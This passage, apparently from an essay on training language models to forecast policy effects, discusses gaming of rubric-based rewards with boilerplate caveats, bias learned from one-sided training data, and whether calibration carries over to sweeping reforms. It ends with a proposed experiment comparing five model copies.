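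> This estimate depends on the baseline and on how people respond. The true effect could be larger or smaller, and people with different values may disagree. New evidence could change this assessment.

The paragraph would fit a basic income, a sugar tax or a new railway equally well, so the user learns nothing from it. *FutureWorld* (2026) raises a related objection to a forecasting system whose rubric rewards the steps of the model's work. It argues that such a reward is only indirectly connected to the goal of predicting correctly.

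Two checks would keep models from getting credit for boilerplate caveats. The developer could show a grader only the caveats from an answer, along with a list of ten policies, and give credit only if the grader can tell which policy the caveats are about. It could also delete each caveat and give credit for it only if readers' forecasts get worse without it. The rubric should cover only the parts of an answer that can't be scored against outcomes, and a high rubric score shouldn't make up for poor probabilities.

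### When every example points the same way

A model can learn the wrong lesson from training data even when every fact in it is correct. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) trained very small models on artificial worlds made of linked variables. The models saw records of what happened when someone changed one variable, and had to predict the effect on another. In every training world, the true effect was positive.

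Xun then tested them on other worlds, where about half the effects were negative. The models predicted a positive effect in 96.3% of the negative cases. The difficulty of some of the evidence can't explain this result, because an ideal reader of the same records would have got the sign wrong in only 19% to 45% of cases.

When retrained with a random sign in each world, a model that saw only records of interventions learned to read the sign in worlds like those it had trained on. On unfamiliar worlds, its predictions were still shifted upwards by almost as much as before (0.21, compared with 0.23). Xun concludes that the models had learned two habits and that random signs removed only the first. The second was to answer "positive" whenever a problem was too unfamiliar for them to use the evidence.

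The largest of these models had under a billion parameters, and they worked with symbols instead of ordinary language, so a leading chatbot may not behave the same way. But published research is lopsided too, since it contains few null results. A sweeping reform is also unfamiliar by definition, which is when a model would fall back on a default answer.

Developers should include training examples of policies that failed or did nothing, and of policies that had opposite results in different places. Each subject needs this mix, because otherwise a model could learn that health programmes work and tariffs don't, and ignore the evidence about the particular policy it is asked about.

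If a type of programme works 80% of the time, a model trained on equal numbers of positive and negative results will be too doubtful about it. A developer could use real trials in their natural proportions to teach the model how often policies work. To teach it to read the evidence, the developer could add pairs of invented cases that differ only in their evidence and have opposite right answers.

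### Does calibration carry over to sweeping questions?

Nobody has tested whether a model that learns calibration on checkable questions is also calibrated about the net effects of sweeping changes. The closest evidence comes from testing models on kinds of checkable question they weren't trained on, and it is mixed. RLCR, Chandak and colleagues' forecasting training and linguistic calibration all improved calibration on subjects outside their training data. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on maths problems and also found improvements on science and trivia questions, but it describes calibration on unfamiliar tasks as still challenging.

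Adjusting a model's confidence using its record on one set of questions can make that confidence less accurate on another. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) tested such adjustments on a broad exam, where the unadjusted model had a Brier score of 0.233. An adjustment fitted to a similar exam improved the score to 0.142, but one fitted to questions about obscure facts worsened it to 0.439. An adjustment learned from election forecasts could fail in the same way on questions about basic income.

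An experiment could measure how calibration changes as questions move further from the training data. A laboratory would start with five copies of one model and train four of them on equal amounts of data:

| Copy | Training data | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | None |
| B | Quiz questions | RLCR |
| C | Resolved forecasts of events | Brier score |
| D | Effects of small trials on individuals | Brier score |
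| E | The same trials as D | Right or wrong |

Each copy would then give probabilities for whether effects are positive or negative at three scales: new trials on individuals, experiments on whole districts like those in Kenya and India, and national reforms with a credible baseline, like Germany's minimum wage. All results would have to come out after the model's training data ended. Comparing D with E would show whether the reward matters or only the data, and comparing D with B and C would show whether a model needs to practise on effects.

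The laboratory would again need about 100 results at each scale to rule out luck. Experiments on whole districts are rare, so collecting enough could take years. In the meantime, simulated societies could partly substitute for them.

Suppose that the claims copy D makes with 80% confidence prove true 79% of the time for individuals, 70% for districts and 60% for countries. Its calibration would then be getting worse with scale, and the developer should train it to be less confident about larger changes. If all three figures stayed near 80%, users would have some reason to trust its confidence about a national basic income, even though that would be a bigger change than any reform in the test.
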